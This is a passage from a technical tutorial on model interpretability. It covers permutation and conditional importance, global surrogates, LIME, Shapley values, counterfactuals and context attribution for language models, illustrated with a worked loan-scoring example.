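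Heiß and colleagues found that drawing effect curves from training data adds negligible bias, although analysts often hold back data for explanations to avoid it. They recommend using the training data, or cross-validation if the model may be overfitted. Cross-validation here means training several models on different parts of the data, drawing each model's curve from the part it did not see, and averaging the curves. Their tests covered two types of model and few features, so the advice is less certain for larger problems. They also note that the advice doesn't extend to permutation importance, where the choice between training and held-out data can change the conclusions.

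### Conditional importance

The corresponding fix for permutation importance is to draw the replacement values from similar people. The analyst shuffles credit history only among applicants with the same savings and job. In the population where credit history and savings match for 98% of applicants, this reduces the importance of credit history from 2.25 to about 0.18. The importance of savings also falls to 0.18, while that of the job stays at 2.

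These numbers measure how much each fact adds once the bank knows the others, which is what a bank needs to know if it wants to remove a question from its application form. They would be a poor description of what the model uses, since credit history and savings together still decide every loan. Two low scores also do not mean the bank can remove both questions, because shuffling the two columns as a pair gives an importance of about 4.5.

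Burk and colleagues show the difference on simulated data. The outcome was 2·x1 + x3 plus noise. The feature x2 did not affect the outcome but had a correlation of 0.8 with x1. A fourth feature was pure noise, and both methods gave it almost no importance.

| Importance in a random forest | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 6.67 | 0.152 | 1.82 |
| Conditional | 3.06 | 0.004 | 1.87 |

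The conditional score for x1 is less than half its permutation score because x2 can partly replace x1. The small permutation score for x2 probably means the forest sometimes used x2 in place of x1, although x2 adds no information of its own.

Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Zhu and Apley report that Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) recommend conditional importance because it avoids unrealistic inputs. They object that it can underestimate important features, which they consider just as bad, and propose an importance score based on ALE. In their test with 200 rows, the ALE-based scores for the two equally important features were 0.202 and 0.379 at their furthest apart, a much narrower gap than with the other methods. Zhu and Apley were testing their own method on functions they had chosen, so independent tests would be useful. Still, their objection to conditional importance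 seems right when the question is what a model relies on.

Conditional importance also depends on a second model that estimates how the features vary together. On bike rental data, Burk and colleagues found that the conditional scores for the year and working-day features differed between two software packages, probably because both packages treated categories as if they were normally distributed numbers. Analysts who report conditional importance should therefore say how they drew the replacement values.

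### What the model uses, what predicts and what causes

An importance ranking describes how much the model relies on each feature, though people often read it as a list of what matters in the world. A feature can rank high without mattering in the world, or matter there and still rank low.

Measuring importance by shuffling a feature can give a positive score to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues show this with a model that predicts x1 − x2, where the two features are identical and neither is related to the outcome. On the original data, the model's output is always 0. Shuffling x1 makes the two features differ, which raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3 and gives x1 an importance of 2. A feature that does affect the outcome can also get an importance of zero. If it changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average, using it doesn't reduce the expected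 squared error, so a model trained to minimise that error can ignore it.

Even "what predicts the outcome" covers several questions. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with a set of biomarkers, who may ask whether a marker is associated with the disease at all, whether measuring it improves predictions when all the others are available, or whether a particular group of markers could replace it. They stress that no single importance score can answer more than one of these questions. Conditional importance suits the second question. A variant called relative feature importance suits the third, because it shuffles a marker among patients who are alike on a chosen group of markers. Ordinary permutation importance reliably indicates association only under fairly strict conditions on how the features depend on one another.

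The claim also determines how much retraining is needed. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one trained model, to a method of training models, and to the real relationship between features and outcome. Auditing one trained model requires no retraining. A claim about the training method requires retraining on different samples of the data, and they advise using about 15 samples and confidence intervals that account for the overlap between them. A claim about the real relationship also requires a model close to the best possible predictor.

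Feature importance and effect curves don't show what causes the outcome. Zhu and Apley use scurvy as an example. Citrus would look important in a model that predicts the disease from how much citrus sailors consume, but boiled citrus juice did not protect them, because boiling destroys the vitamin C that prevents scurvy. An analyst could not learn this from the model without data on vitamin C.

The confusion tends to arise when one group hands results to another. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and think they have explained the model, while decision-makers want to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention. At the bank, the risk manager might see that savings have an importance of 2.25 and propose a savings scheme to reduce defaults. The importance value does support a prediction about scores, since savings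 raise the score of anyone with a long credit history, but it doesn't show whether savings make people more likely to repay. A steady income might produce both the savings and the repayments, in which case the scheme would improve scores without reducing defaults. The bank would need an experiment, or explicit assumptions about causes, to find out.

### Access and cost

All of these methods except retraining are model-agnostic. The table gives the number of model runs for one feature and n applicants. The example column is for 10,000 applicants, 100 grid points, 50 shuffles and 100 random samples per Shapley value.

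| Method | What it needs besides queries | Model runs per feature | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence and ICE | A sample of inputs | n × grid points | 1,000,000 |
| ALE | A sample of inputs | 2n | 20,000 |
| Permutation importance | Inputs with true outcomes | n × shuffles, plus n once | 510,000 |
| Conditional importance | The same, plus a model of how the features vary together | n × shuffles, plus n once | 510,000 |
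| Averaged Shapley values, estimated by sampling | A sample of inputs | 2n × samples | 2,000,000 |
| Retraining without the feature | Training data, true outcomes and the training method | n, plus n once | 20,000 and one new model |

On a laptop, Zhu and Apley needed less than a second per feature to compute importance from an ALE curve, 10 seconds to a minute for permutation importance with 50 shuffles, and 12 to 40 minutes for averaged Shapley values. The loan model takes far less computation, since a yes-or-no fact needs only two grid points and an analyst can check all eight kinds of applicant exactly.

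An outside auditor with query access can therefore produce most of these explanations, but only with a realistic sample of applicants. If the auditor makes up applicants by choosing each fact independently, the correlations between facts disappear, and even ALE and conditional importance will reflect a population the bank does not serve.

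## Simple models that imitate the whole model

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates the whole complex model, whereas importance scores and effect curves take one feature at a time. For the bank's risk manager, it might be a formula with three weights or a decision tree that fits on a page. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the complex model as a teacher and the surrogate as its imitator. An early method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995 for extracting trees from neural networks.

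### Two surrogates for the loan model

The analyst first chooses a set of inputs, which can be the model's training data or, as lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) suggest, new data with the same distribution. The analyst then runs the model on each input and records the output. Next, the analyst fits a readable model to predict these outputs rather than the true outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Finally, the analyst compares the two models on inputs held back from the fitting.

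This needs only one model run per input, far fewer than a partial-dependence curve.

The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so there is nothing to hold back. The linear formula that comes closest to the eight scores, measured by squared error, is

g = −0.75 + 2·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5·x3

| Applicant (x1, x2, x3) | Score | Surrogate | Lender's decision | Surrogate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
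| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.75 | denied | denied |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | denied | denied |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.75 | denied | denied |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.25 | approved | denied |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.25 | denied | denied |
| 1, 1, 0 (B) | 2 | 2.75 | denied | denied |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2.75 | denied | denied |
| 1, 1, 1 (A) | 5 | 4.25 | approved | approved |

The simple model's three weights equal the partial-dependence slopes from the previous section. It again gives savings 1.5 points when they are really worth either 3 points or nothing, and every score it predicts is off by 0.75 points.

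The surrogate reproduces seven of the eight decisions. It wrongly rejects the applicant with a long credit history and savings but no job. Lowering the cut-off enough to approve this applicant would not help, because it would also approve B and one other rejected applicant, who both have higher surrogate scores.

A decision tree fitted to the decisions does better. It checks whether the applicant has a long credit history and, if so, whether they have savings. It approves applicants with both and matches the lender's decision all eight times. The tree doesn't use whether the applicant has a job, which has the largest weight in the linear surrogate. Both surrogates are right about the job, because the linear surrogate describes the score and the tree describes the decision.

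The difference also appears when the analyst fits a linear formula instead of a tree. With approval coded as 1 and denial as 0, the fitted formula is −0.25 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3. With a cut-off of 0.5, it also reproduces all eight decisions and leaves out the job.

### Measuring how well the imitation works

For numerical outputs, the usual measure of fidelity is R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate explains:

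R² = 1 − Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the model's average output. The linear surrogate's average squared error is 0.5625 and the variance of the scores is 2.6875, so R² is 0.79. For decisions, analysts more often report the share on which the two models agree. The two measures can differ. For example, the linear formula fitted to the decisions explains only 67% of their variance but matches all of them once a cut-off is applied to its output.

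Agreement can overstate how well a surrogate imitates the model when one answer is common. If the lender's model denies 75% of applicants, a surrogate that denies everyone agrees with it 75% of the time, although it explains nothing. R² gives no credit for a constant prediction, but anyone who reports agreement should also report the agreement that the best constant answer would achieve.

A single average also hides where the surrogate fails. *ReasonX* (2026) measures a surrogate tree's fidelity at each leaf, as the estimated probability that the original model gives the same prediction there. Written as a tree, the savings-only rule has 100% fidelity in the leaf for people without savings and 50% in the leaf for people with savings. This partly answers Rudin's complaint that readers cannot tell which explanations are wrong, since they at least learn which group's explanations are less reliable.

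*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) turns the trade-off between fidelity and simplicity into a design goal, which for a decision tree could be

minimise: share of disagreements + λ · number of leaves

The analyst chooses λ, which is how much agreement they would give up to remove one leaf. At λ = 0.01, the three-leaf tree for the loan decisions has a penalty of 0.03 and the rule "deny everyone" has a penalty of 0.26. At λ = 0.2, the penalties are 0.6 and 0.45, so the useless rule has the lower penalty. Algorithms that solve this kind of problem exactly were built to learn readable models from true outcomes, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that they can also produce surrogates if the analyst gives them the teacher's outputs instead.

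### Trees with formulas in their leaves

An ordinary tree predicts one constant per leaf, so it imitates a steady rise poorly. A model-based tree fits a small formula, usually linear, in each leaf. For the loan score, it needs only one split, on whether a person has a long credit history. The score is 2·x1 for people without one and 2·x1 + 3·x3 for people with one. These two leaves reproduce every score exactly, while an ordinary tree needs six leaves to do the same.

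*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms for growing model-based trees. SLIM tries every possible split and keeps the one that most improves the fit. GUIDE, MOB and CTree first use statistical tests to pick a feature, then look for the best place to split it.

In one simulation, SLIM imitated a set of boosted trees on data where two continuous features interacted smoothly. With a lenient stopping rule, it produced about two leaves on average and an R² of 0.963 on held-out data. A stricter rule raised R² to 0.991 but produced about 14 leaves, and few readers would think the extra 0.028 was worth about 12 more formulas.

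Model-based trees did much better when the population contained distinct groups. In a second simulation, the slope of one feature depended on two others. SLIM and GUIDE split on those two. At the setting Herbinger and colleagues examined most closely, they needed four leaves in every run. MOB and CTree tended to split on the feature whose slope varied, so they needed many more leaves and still had lower fidelity. In some other tests, however, MOB and CTree were more stable: the groups they found changed less when the training data changed slightly.

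*Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) represents smooth interactions differently, using a tree in which each node holds a curve for one feature. The prediction is found by multiplying the curves along each path and adding the products. In a simulation with eight features, nine curves explained 97% of the variance of a function that included a three-way interaction. To represent the loan score, a function tree would need one node for the job and a path that multiplies a function of credit history by a function of savings.

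### Rules from an ensemble

In a random forest, every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule, such as "if history is long and savings are present, approve". Each rule is easy to read, but a forest of several hundred trees has too many to read through. Rule extraction reduces them to a short list. The inTrees method, for example, collects paths from the forest, drops redundant conditions, and builds an ordered list that favours rules with few errors. Each applicant gets the prediction of the first rule in the list that fits them.

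According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to turn any random forest or boosted ensemble into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every input. Perfect fidelity is therefore possible in principle for these ensembles, but the tree may still be too large to read. Vidal and Schiffer also showed that checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble on every input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. In practice, analysts measure fidelity on a sample of inputs instead.

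### Twelve methods compared on random forests

In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods and, for reference, an ordinary decision tree trained on the true outcomes. They used 11 simulation settings, each repeated 100 times, and 67 public data sets with ten-fold cross-validation. Of these data sets, 28 had numerical outcomes (regression) and 39 had categories (classification).

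| How the method works | Methods |
|---|---|
| Fits a readable model to the forest's outputs | Linear model, OC-CART (an ordinary tree), CTree, MOB, SLIM, GUIDE |
| Uses one tree to represent the forest | MRT picks the existing tree most similar to the others; ART builds a new one |
| Takes rules from the forest's own trees | inTrees |
| Grows new trees on the forest's outputs and takes rules from those | SIRUS, Node Harvest, RuleFit |

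An outsider with only query access to the forest could use every method except MRT, ART and inTrees, which need the forest's trees.

The researchers measured how far each method's predictions differed from the forest's, using root mean squared error for numeric predictions and the share of mismatches for categorical ones. They also compared the variables each method used with those the forest's trees used. They measured size by counting splits, rule conditions or coefficients, and they recorded running time and accuracy on the true outcomes. In the simulations, where they knew which variables mattered, they counted how many relevant and irrelevant variables each method used.

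No method came first on everything. These were the leaders on the public data sets:

| Aim | Numerical outcomes | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM | inTrees, then CTree and OC-CART |
| Use the same variables as the forest | MRT, then SIRUS | MRT, then inTrees |
| Stay small | ART | ART and CTree |
| Predict the true outcomes | SLIM | inTrees |

SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 regression data sets. The plain linear model was among the best three on 14 of them but beat SLIM on only three. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend the linear model where it does about as well as SLIM, because one set of weights is easier to interpret than a different set in each leaf. In the regression simulations, ART needed only three or four splits, while MRT, which inherits an unpruned tree, reached 671 in one setting.

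Some different methods did best in the simulations. Node Harvest matched the forest's predictions most consistently in the regression settings, and it often found the relevant variables without including irrelevant ones. But on the public data it returned results for only 13 of the 28 regression data sets, mostly because of numerical errors. ART and RuleFit each failed on two of the 28 because they ran for more than 24 hours, and ART also ran out of time on most runs for a third data set. RuleFit returned no results for two of the classification data sets. SLIM failed on some runs for four regression data sets. Six of the methods (the linear model, GUIDE, MOB, SLIM, SIRUS and Node Harvest) were left out of the classification tests, mostly because their software did not support classification.

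When the methods did finish, they were usually fast. On the regression data sets, the median time was about a minute for ART and RuleFit, and 0.85 minutes for SLIM. OC-CART was among the fastest throughout. The computers differed, so these times are approximate. Software upkeep may be a bigger obstacle than running time. inTrees, SIRUS and Node Harvest have been removed from CRAN, the main repository for R packages, and the researchers had to adapt inTrees to work with their forests.

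The rankings call for some caution because they don't show how large the gaps were and mostly come from default settings. The split counts ignore the formulas in SLIM's leaves, which makes SLIM look simpler than it is. MOB and CTree had constants in their leaves this time, which probably explains part of SLIM's lead over them.

### Similar predictions from different variables

A surrogate can match a forest's predictions without using the same variables, which is the study's most important finding for anyone who reads a surrogate as an explanation. In one simulation, where the outcome depended on an exclusive-or rule (true when exactly one of two conditions holds), RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best but had low similarity in the variables it used. The linear model did the same in the settings with linear effects. In two regression simulations, MRT came closest to the forest's use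 of variables but furthest from its predictions.

This can happen with the loan model. Suppose again that credit history and savings match for 98% of applicants, so a tree using only savings agrees with the lender 99% of the time. Mairhöfer and colleagues generally required each leaf to hold at least 10% of the training data, a common way to keep trees small. Under that rule, a tree that split on savings could not then split on credit history, because the leaf for people with savings but no credit history would hold only 1% of applicants.

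Comparing the variables as well as the predictions would expose such a tree, but it wouldn't prove that a surrogate combines the variables correctly. In a simulation with only two variables, ten methods got a perfect similarity score because they all used both.

### Training a readable model instead

Rudin objects to surrogates because they can give a false reason for a correct output, as ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS may have done. She suggests calling them "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. She also notes that a bank that adds a surrogate to a faulty model has two models to troubleshoot.

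If a readable model is trained on the true outcomes and used to make the decisions, the reasons it shows are necessarily the real ones. An algorithm called CORELS produced such a model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. The model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A model with fewer inputs also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain an error.

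Finding the best short model is a hard computing problem and takes expertise that many organisations lack. But CORELS solved this one in under a minute, and for high-stakes decisions, avoiding a bad model is worth the extra work. The case for finding a short model seems strong whenever the data is a table of meaningful features and the organisation is free to change its model. Surrogates can strengthen that case, because if a short surrogate predicts repayments as well as the bank's model does, the bank has little reason to keep the original.

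### When the model is fixed or belongs to someone else

Applicant B, the auditor and a regulator can't retrain the bank's model. Training their own readable model could show how to predict repayment, but not why the bank turned B down. Rudin accepts that companies profit from keeping models secret and thinks only policy can change this. She considers two rules for high-stakes decisions: a ban on black boxes where an equally accurate readable model exists, and a weaker rule requiring companies to report how accurate readable models are. Without such rules, outsiders have to study the model that makes the decisions.

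Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested how much outsiders can learn about a model by querying it. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a risk factor, and others contained an implausible jump. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using only queries.

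The language model's surrogates had an average R² of 0.976 on patients from a later period, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate an analyst fitted. Access to the weights of two neural networks barely helped, raising R² from 0.947 to 0.951. But the language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42, so the more faithful surrogates are too long for a doctor to understand at a glance.

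The audits found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. One of these flaws changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, so a surrogate that missed it could still have matched the model for everyone else. The prompt named the three kinds of flaw to look for. A script written to look for the same three kinds found all 24 flaws, so the results don't show that a language model is necessary. The audits also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the reports that could be checked, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of those described real but small effects, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

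With query access, an outsider can test whether a surrogate uses the same inputs as the model, as well as whether its predictions match. If a surrogate of the bank's model uses only savings, the auditor can submit an applicant with savings but no credit history. If the bank's model refuses an applicant the surrogate would approve, it must use something besides savings. The applicant may be unrealistic, but this doesn't matter for testing which facts the model uses. An auditor should make such checks before reporting that a model does or doesn't depend on race.

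The stroke models also support Rudin's argument. The logistic regression, a fairly readable model, ranked patients by risk as well as the neural network and the boosted trees did. A hospital with one of the more complex models would have had little reason to explain it rather than replace it with the regression.

### Images and text

Global surrogates work best on tables, because a rule such as "savings are present" means the same thing in every row. In a tree built on the pixels of photographs, a rule about one pixel's brightness has no consistent meaning, because that pixel may show fur in one picture and sky in the next. The digit-recognition task in the comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues avoided this problem because its inputs were the seven segments of an electronic display.

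An analyst can fit a surrogate to an image model by labelling recognisable things in the photographs, such as snow, fur or a collar, and training the surrogate to predict the network's output from those labels. The surrogate can only reveal the influence of things that were labelled. If most dogs photographed in snow are huskies, it may also attribute to fur a prediction that the network based on snow. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images. A surrogate fitted near one input has an easier task because it only needs to describe parts of a single picture.

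Simple surrogates can imitate some text models better than others. A linear surrogate fitted to word counts could probably have exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting", because that word pointed to the same class wherever it appeared. It would fail on the model that checked a claim about Rodney King, since word counts don't capture matches between two texts. A chatbot is harder still to imitate because its replies can't be reduced to a single score. An analyst would have to pick a narrow output, such as whether the chatbot refuses a request, and describe each request by features that people can read.

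## Explaining one prediction by changing its input

Changing applicant B's facts and running the model again is a more direct way to find out why B scored 2 than using a surrogate for the whole model. Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals all work this way and need only to query the model. They differ in how many facts they change at once and what they replace them with.

### Occlusion

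Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls. Zhou (2023), in *Post Hoc, Local and Model-Agnostic Explanations*, a set of tutorial slides, writes the score of feature i as

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

The analyst changes one feature at a time and keeps the others at their actual values. The model runs once on the original input and once for each changed feature, so the loan model, with three features, takes four runs. On a photograph, the analyst covers one patch at a time with grey, so a grid of 14 by 14 patches takes 197 runs.

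If occlusion removes a fact by setting it to 0, it gives applicant A 2 points for the job, 3 for credit history and 3 for savings. These add up to 8, although A's score is 5. Removing either the credit history or the savings lowers the score by the whole 3 points, so occlusion credits all 3 to each of them. Applicant B gets 2, 0 and 0.

Occlusion instead underestimates a feature's effect when another feature can stand in for it. In an example from Zhou's slides, a model rates how positive a sentence is and gives "It's good and beautiful" 0.95. Without "beautiful" the rating is still 0.89, so occlusion attributes only 0.06 to the word. But "beautiful" on its own gets 0.90, compared with 0.49 for an empty text, so the word has a strong effect that occlusion misses because "good" keeps the rating high.

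Repeating the calculation on the same model gives the same scores, but they can change if you use a black or blurred patch instead of a grey one, or a patch of a different size. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) write in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* that occlusion, like partial dependence, can produce unrealistic inputs when features are correlated.

### LIME

LIME changes many features at once and summarises the results with a simple formula. For tables, as Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe it, LIME draws new rows at random from normal distributions with the same means and spreads as the data. It runs the model on each row and gives more weight to rows close to the chosen input x. It then fits a linear formula g:

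minimise: Σ w(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + penalty for a complicated g

w(z) = exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum is over the new rows z, d is each row's distance from x, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty can limit the formula to a few features. Every feature varies across the sample. The model runs once per row. The analyst chooses the number of rows, and inputs with more features generally need more.

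The loan model has only eight possible rows, so the analyst can use all of them and skip the penalty. Suppose a row's weight halves for each fact that differs from the applicant's. The formula fitted around A then has a coefficient of 2 for each of the three facts. Around B, the coefficients are 2 for the job, 1 for credit history and 2 for savings. B has no savings, so the savings coefficient estimates that adding them would produce a gain of 2, while the true gain is 3.

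Other kernel widths give different answers:

| Effect of each changed fact on a row's weight | Savings, around A | Credit history, around B | Savings, around B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Halves it | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cuts it to a tenth | 2.73 | 0.27 | 2.73 |

LIME's explanation depends on the kernel width, and nothing in the method determines which width is right. With no weighting, LIME reproduces the global surrogate from the previous section and treats A and B alike. With a very narrow kernel, it approaches the effect of switching one fact at a time, which for A is the occlusion score.

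Laugel and colleagues found that the default kernel width often makes the formula too global, so features that matter across the whole dataset hide those that matter near x. They measured how well LIME's formula matched a classifier's decisions in a small region around each input, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a credit dataset the average was 0.67. A narrower kernel raised it only to 0.70, and on one of the other datasets it made the match slightly worse.

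Their alternative first searches outwards from x for the nearest input that gets a different decision, then samples around that input. It scored 0.85 on the credit data. They tested their own method with their own measure, but their reasoning is convincing because a sample in which every row gets the same decision can't show where the decision changes.

The weights also vary somewhat between runs, because each run samples new rows at random. Drawing more rows reduces this variation but doesn't help with the choice of width.

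### Shapley values

Game theorists devised Shapley values to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for x and its output for a baseline, which stands for missing information. The analyst starts from the baseline, switches the features to the applicant's values one after another, and records how much each switch changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

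φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes feature i, and n is the number of features. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the other features have the baseline's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

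With a baseline of all zeros, applicant A's savings add 3 to the score if the credit history is already in place and nothing if it isn't. Credit history comes before savings in half of the orders, so savings get a Shapley value of 1.5, and by the same reasoning so does credit history. The job adds 2 in every order, so its value is 2. The three values sum to 5, the difference between A's score and the baseline's. Shapley values always sum to this difference, unlike occlusion scores.

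Word scores can also be negative. Zhou shows a model that correctly rates a film review as positive, although the review calls the plot shaky. "Memorable" gets a score of 0.48, "great" 0.37 and "shaky" −0.39.

The exact calculation needs the model's output for every set of features. With n features there are 2ⁿ sets, which is 8 for the loan model and 1,048,576 for a model with 20 features. If the baseline is a population, each v(S) is an average over many rows, so 20 features with 100 rows would take about 105 million runs.

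KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the values from a sample of these sets. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear formula, but the weight of a set depends only on its size:

weight of S = (n − 1) / [ (number of sets of that size) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

The formula must also match the model exactly at the baseline and at x. With ten features, a set of one feature has 70 times the weight of a set of five, because very small and very large sets isolate individual features best. With three features, all six sets between the empty and full sets have the same weight, and the regression gives A exactly (2, 1.5, 1.5). If the analyst uses every set, KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values. With 2,000 sampled sets and 100 background rows, it runs the model 200,000 times, and its estimates vary between samples.

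### Choosing a baseline

Each baseline answers a different question about the same applicant. The table gives the Shapley values in the order job, credit history, savings.

| Baseline | Applicant A | Applicant B | Difference divided for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with none of the three | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All eight kinds of applicant | 1, 1.125, 1.125 | 1, 0.375, −1.125 | 0.25 |
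| The two kinds who get the loan | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −3 | −2 |

The all-zero baseline hides the effect of B's lack of savings, which is what B most needs to know. It compares B with someone who also has no savings, so savings cannot explain any of the difference. When B is compared with the whole population, the lack of savings contributes −1.125, because half of the other applicants have some. When B is compared with the people who got the loan, it contributes −3.

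Zero is rarely a neutral baseline, though it is a convenient default. Zero usually means black in a photograph, so a black baseline gives no credit to the black pixels of a dark object. Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, also needs a baseline and has the same problem. Successful applicants seem the natural comparison for someone who asks why they were refused, while the risk manager would more likely want the whole population. The explanation should include its baseline in either case, since a reader can't work it out from the numbers.

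### Conditional and interventional values

When the baseline is a population, interventional Shapley values fill in the features outside S by drawing from the whole population, while conditional Shapley values draw only from people who match the applicant on the features in S. The two agree when the features are independent, as in the table above. Otherwise they can differ widely, and researchers disagree about which to use.

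Suppose again that credit history and savings match for 98% of applicants, and that the bank uses the formula 2·x1 + 3·x3, which ignores credit history.

| Shapley values for applicant A | Credit history | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1.5 |
| Conditional | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Credit history has an interventional value of 0 because changing it never changes the score. Its conditional value is 0.72 because knowing that A has a long history makes it fairly certain that A has savings too.

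Like conditional importance, conditional values avoid running the model on unlikely combinations of feature values, but they depend on an estimate of how the features vary together. They also credit features the model doesn't use. An applicant who built up a credit history because of that 0.72 would gain nothing from this bank.

Interventional values suit applicant B better, since B wants to know how the bank's formula used B's data. Conditional values can help an auditor who suspects indirect discrimination. If race predicts postcode and the formula uses postcode, conditional values can give race a share of the score even though the formula doesn't include race. That share therefore doesn't show that the bank uses race as an input.

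### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual doesn't divide the score at all. It is the smallest change to the input that alters the decision:

minimise: d(x, x′), subject to: decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

In Zhou's example, a model rejects a mortgage application from someone who earns $50,000 but would approve it if they earned $60,000 and their age, job, debt and the price of the house stayed the same. For B, the counterfactual is to add savings, which raises the score from 2 to 5 (see the second section).

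When part of the input changes, everything else stays fixed. The number of runs depends on how far the search has to go. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to try. For continuous features, a program can test random points at growing distances from x until the decision flips, which is how Laugel and colleagues found their nearest point.

The counterfactual depends on how the analyst measures distance. In the earlier example, a bank grades credit history and savings from 0 to 1. The applicant with a job and 0.6 on both scored 2.6 under the original formula, and raising either grade by 0.133 would bring the score to 3. These two counterfactuals are equally close, so the program's choice between them is arbitrary. If the analyst counts a step in credit history as twice as hard as one in savings, the savings change is closer and the program returns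 it.

Counterfactuals also tend to fall on the threshold. On the graded scale, B needs a savings grade of only one third, which gives a score of exactly 3. If the bank then adjusts its model slightly, B may save the suggested amount and still be refused.

Carrillo and colleagues consider counterfactuals useful to people who want to overturn an unfavourable decision. But a person may not be able to make the smallest change in the data that would overturn it. Someone who has only a job would need both savings and a long credit history, which takes years to build. The hospital team in the second section ruled out changes to fixed features, but that solves only part of the problem.

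The assumption that everything else stays fixed may also be wrong. If B raises the money by closing an old credit account, B may lose the long credit history, and the score will stay at 2. A bank that wants to give usable advice should measure distance by the effort a change takes, give several options and say how long the offer stands.

### From table columns to passages of text

When a language model answers a question about documents it was given, people may want to know which passages led to a particular statement in the answer. Context attribution addresses this by treating passages as features and removing them.

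The analyst removes passages from the input, keeps the question fixed, and measures how probable the original answer, word for word, is without them. Removing one passage at a time, called leave-one-out, is occlusion applied to text and takes one run per passage.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), an early method of this kind, adapts LIME to the task. It splits the context into sentences and keeps random subsets of them, including each sentence with probability one half. For each subset, it computes p, the probability of the original answer, and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear formula better. It then fits the formula with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores. Unlike LIME, ContextCite doesn't weight the subsets by closeness to the full context.

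ContextCite needs few runs because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so most weights in its linear formula are zero. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, it needed 32 runs to find two sentences that mattered in a context of 98. Removing both had about the same effect as adding up the effects of removing each one alone, so a linear formula worked well. It would work less well on a question that needs two facts together, as the loan model needs both credit history and savings.

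The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the main measure of accuracy. The analyst removes random sets of sentences, adds up the scores of those that remain, and checks whether these sums rank the sets in the same order as the actual probabilities do. A score of 1 means the two orders match exactly. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and text similarity on two small language models.

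### Reducing the number of runs

ContextCite improves slowly with more runs. *SelfCite* (2025) reports that increasing the number of runs eightfold, from 32 to 256, raised the average quality of ContextCite's citations from 64.3 to 68.9 out of 100.

You can reduce the number of runs by using the results so far to decide which passages to remove next. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach and reports up to 30% fewer queries than existing methods, with equal or better attributions. The method needs only the probabilities of the answer's words, so it can run on a commercial model whose provider reveals them.

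Shapley values are harder to adapt to long documents. *TracLLM* (2025) notes that sampling only a few random orders of the passages gives poor estimates, while sampling many takes too much computation. Its method instead searches the context step by step for the passages that contribute most to the output.

Another approach is to do the heavy computation only once. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that govern how much it draws on each earlier word. A model has many sets of these weights, called heads, and a plain average over them is unreliable. The paper's method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head by predicting the effects of removing parts of the input on 2,000 training examples.

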